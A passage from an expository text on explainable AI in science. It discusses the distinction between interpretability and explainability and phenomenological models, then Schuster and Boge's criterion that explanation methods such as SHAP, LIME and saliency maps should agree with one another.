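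*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses *interpretability* to mean understanding how a model works and *explainability* to mean connecting it to existing scientific knowledge. It argues that a genuine discovery needs a high degree of both. Cosmologists, for instance, have formulas for how the density of a dark matter halo changes with distance from its centre. They know what each number in these formulas does, but they can't explain why the density changes in that way.

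A halo formula is thus interpretable but not fully explainable. It is a *phenomenological* model, which captures a pattern without deriving it from basic principles. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a reply to Sullivan, proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological too, whereas Sullivan compares them to idealised models such as Schelling's.

Gambhir and colleagues' definition of explanation requires knowledge from outside the model, which agrees with Oh and Jin. But connecting a model to existing knowledge isn't the same as testing it. The developers of the sexual orientation network connected their results to a theory about hormones, but the connection was unconvincing. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to use the results of an interpretation, partly to avoid confirmation bias.

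Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would avoid the problem by analysing models without making any explanatory claims about real-world phenomena. This is a sensible rule for what an analysis of a model can establish, but it would be too strict as a rule for what scientists may investigate, since Wong and colleagues' substructures were worth testing.

### Agreement between explanation methods

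Scientists often trust a result more if several methods lead to it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this to explanations of AI systems. Methods with the same goal should give similar explanations of the same case. If E₁(z) and E₂(z) are two methods' explanations of a case z, and t converts the second into the format of the first, the requirement is:

d(E₁(z), t(E₂(z))) < ε

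Here d measures how much the explanations differ, and ε is the largest difference acceptable for the purpose. The methods should also normally give different explanations for very different cases. Otherwise they might agree only because they always produce much the same explanation.

Schuster and Boge add that each method must first be consistent by itself, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Many saliency methods fail this test. When researchers compared maps of trained networks with maps of untrained networks with random weights, the two looked very similar. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned.

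The methods must share a goal, because disagreement between methods with different goals doesn't count against either. Conditional and interventional Shapley values, for example, disagree about the two barometers because they measure different things. But even methods with the same goal can disagree. In some studies, SHAP has rarely agreed with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input.

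Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how well their criteria identify correct explanations. Agreement also supports conclusions only about what all the methods examined. If SHAP, LIME and a saliency map all highlight the laterality marker on an X-ray, we can be more confident that the network uses the marker. But they all examined the same network, so their agreement is no evidence that the marker is related to the disease. Schuster and Boge accept that SHAP doesn't generally establish causes, but note that it can sometimes identify possible causes for researchers to confirm by experiment.
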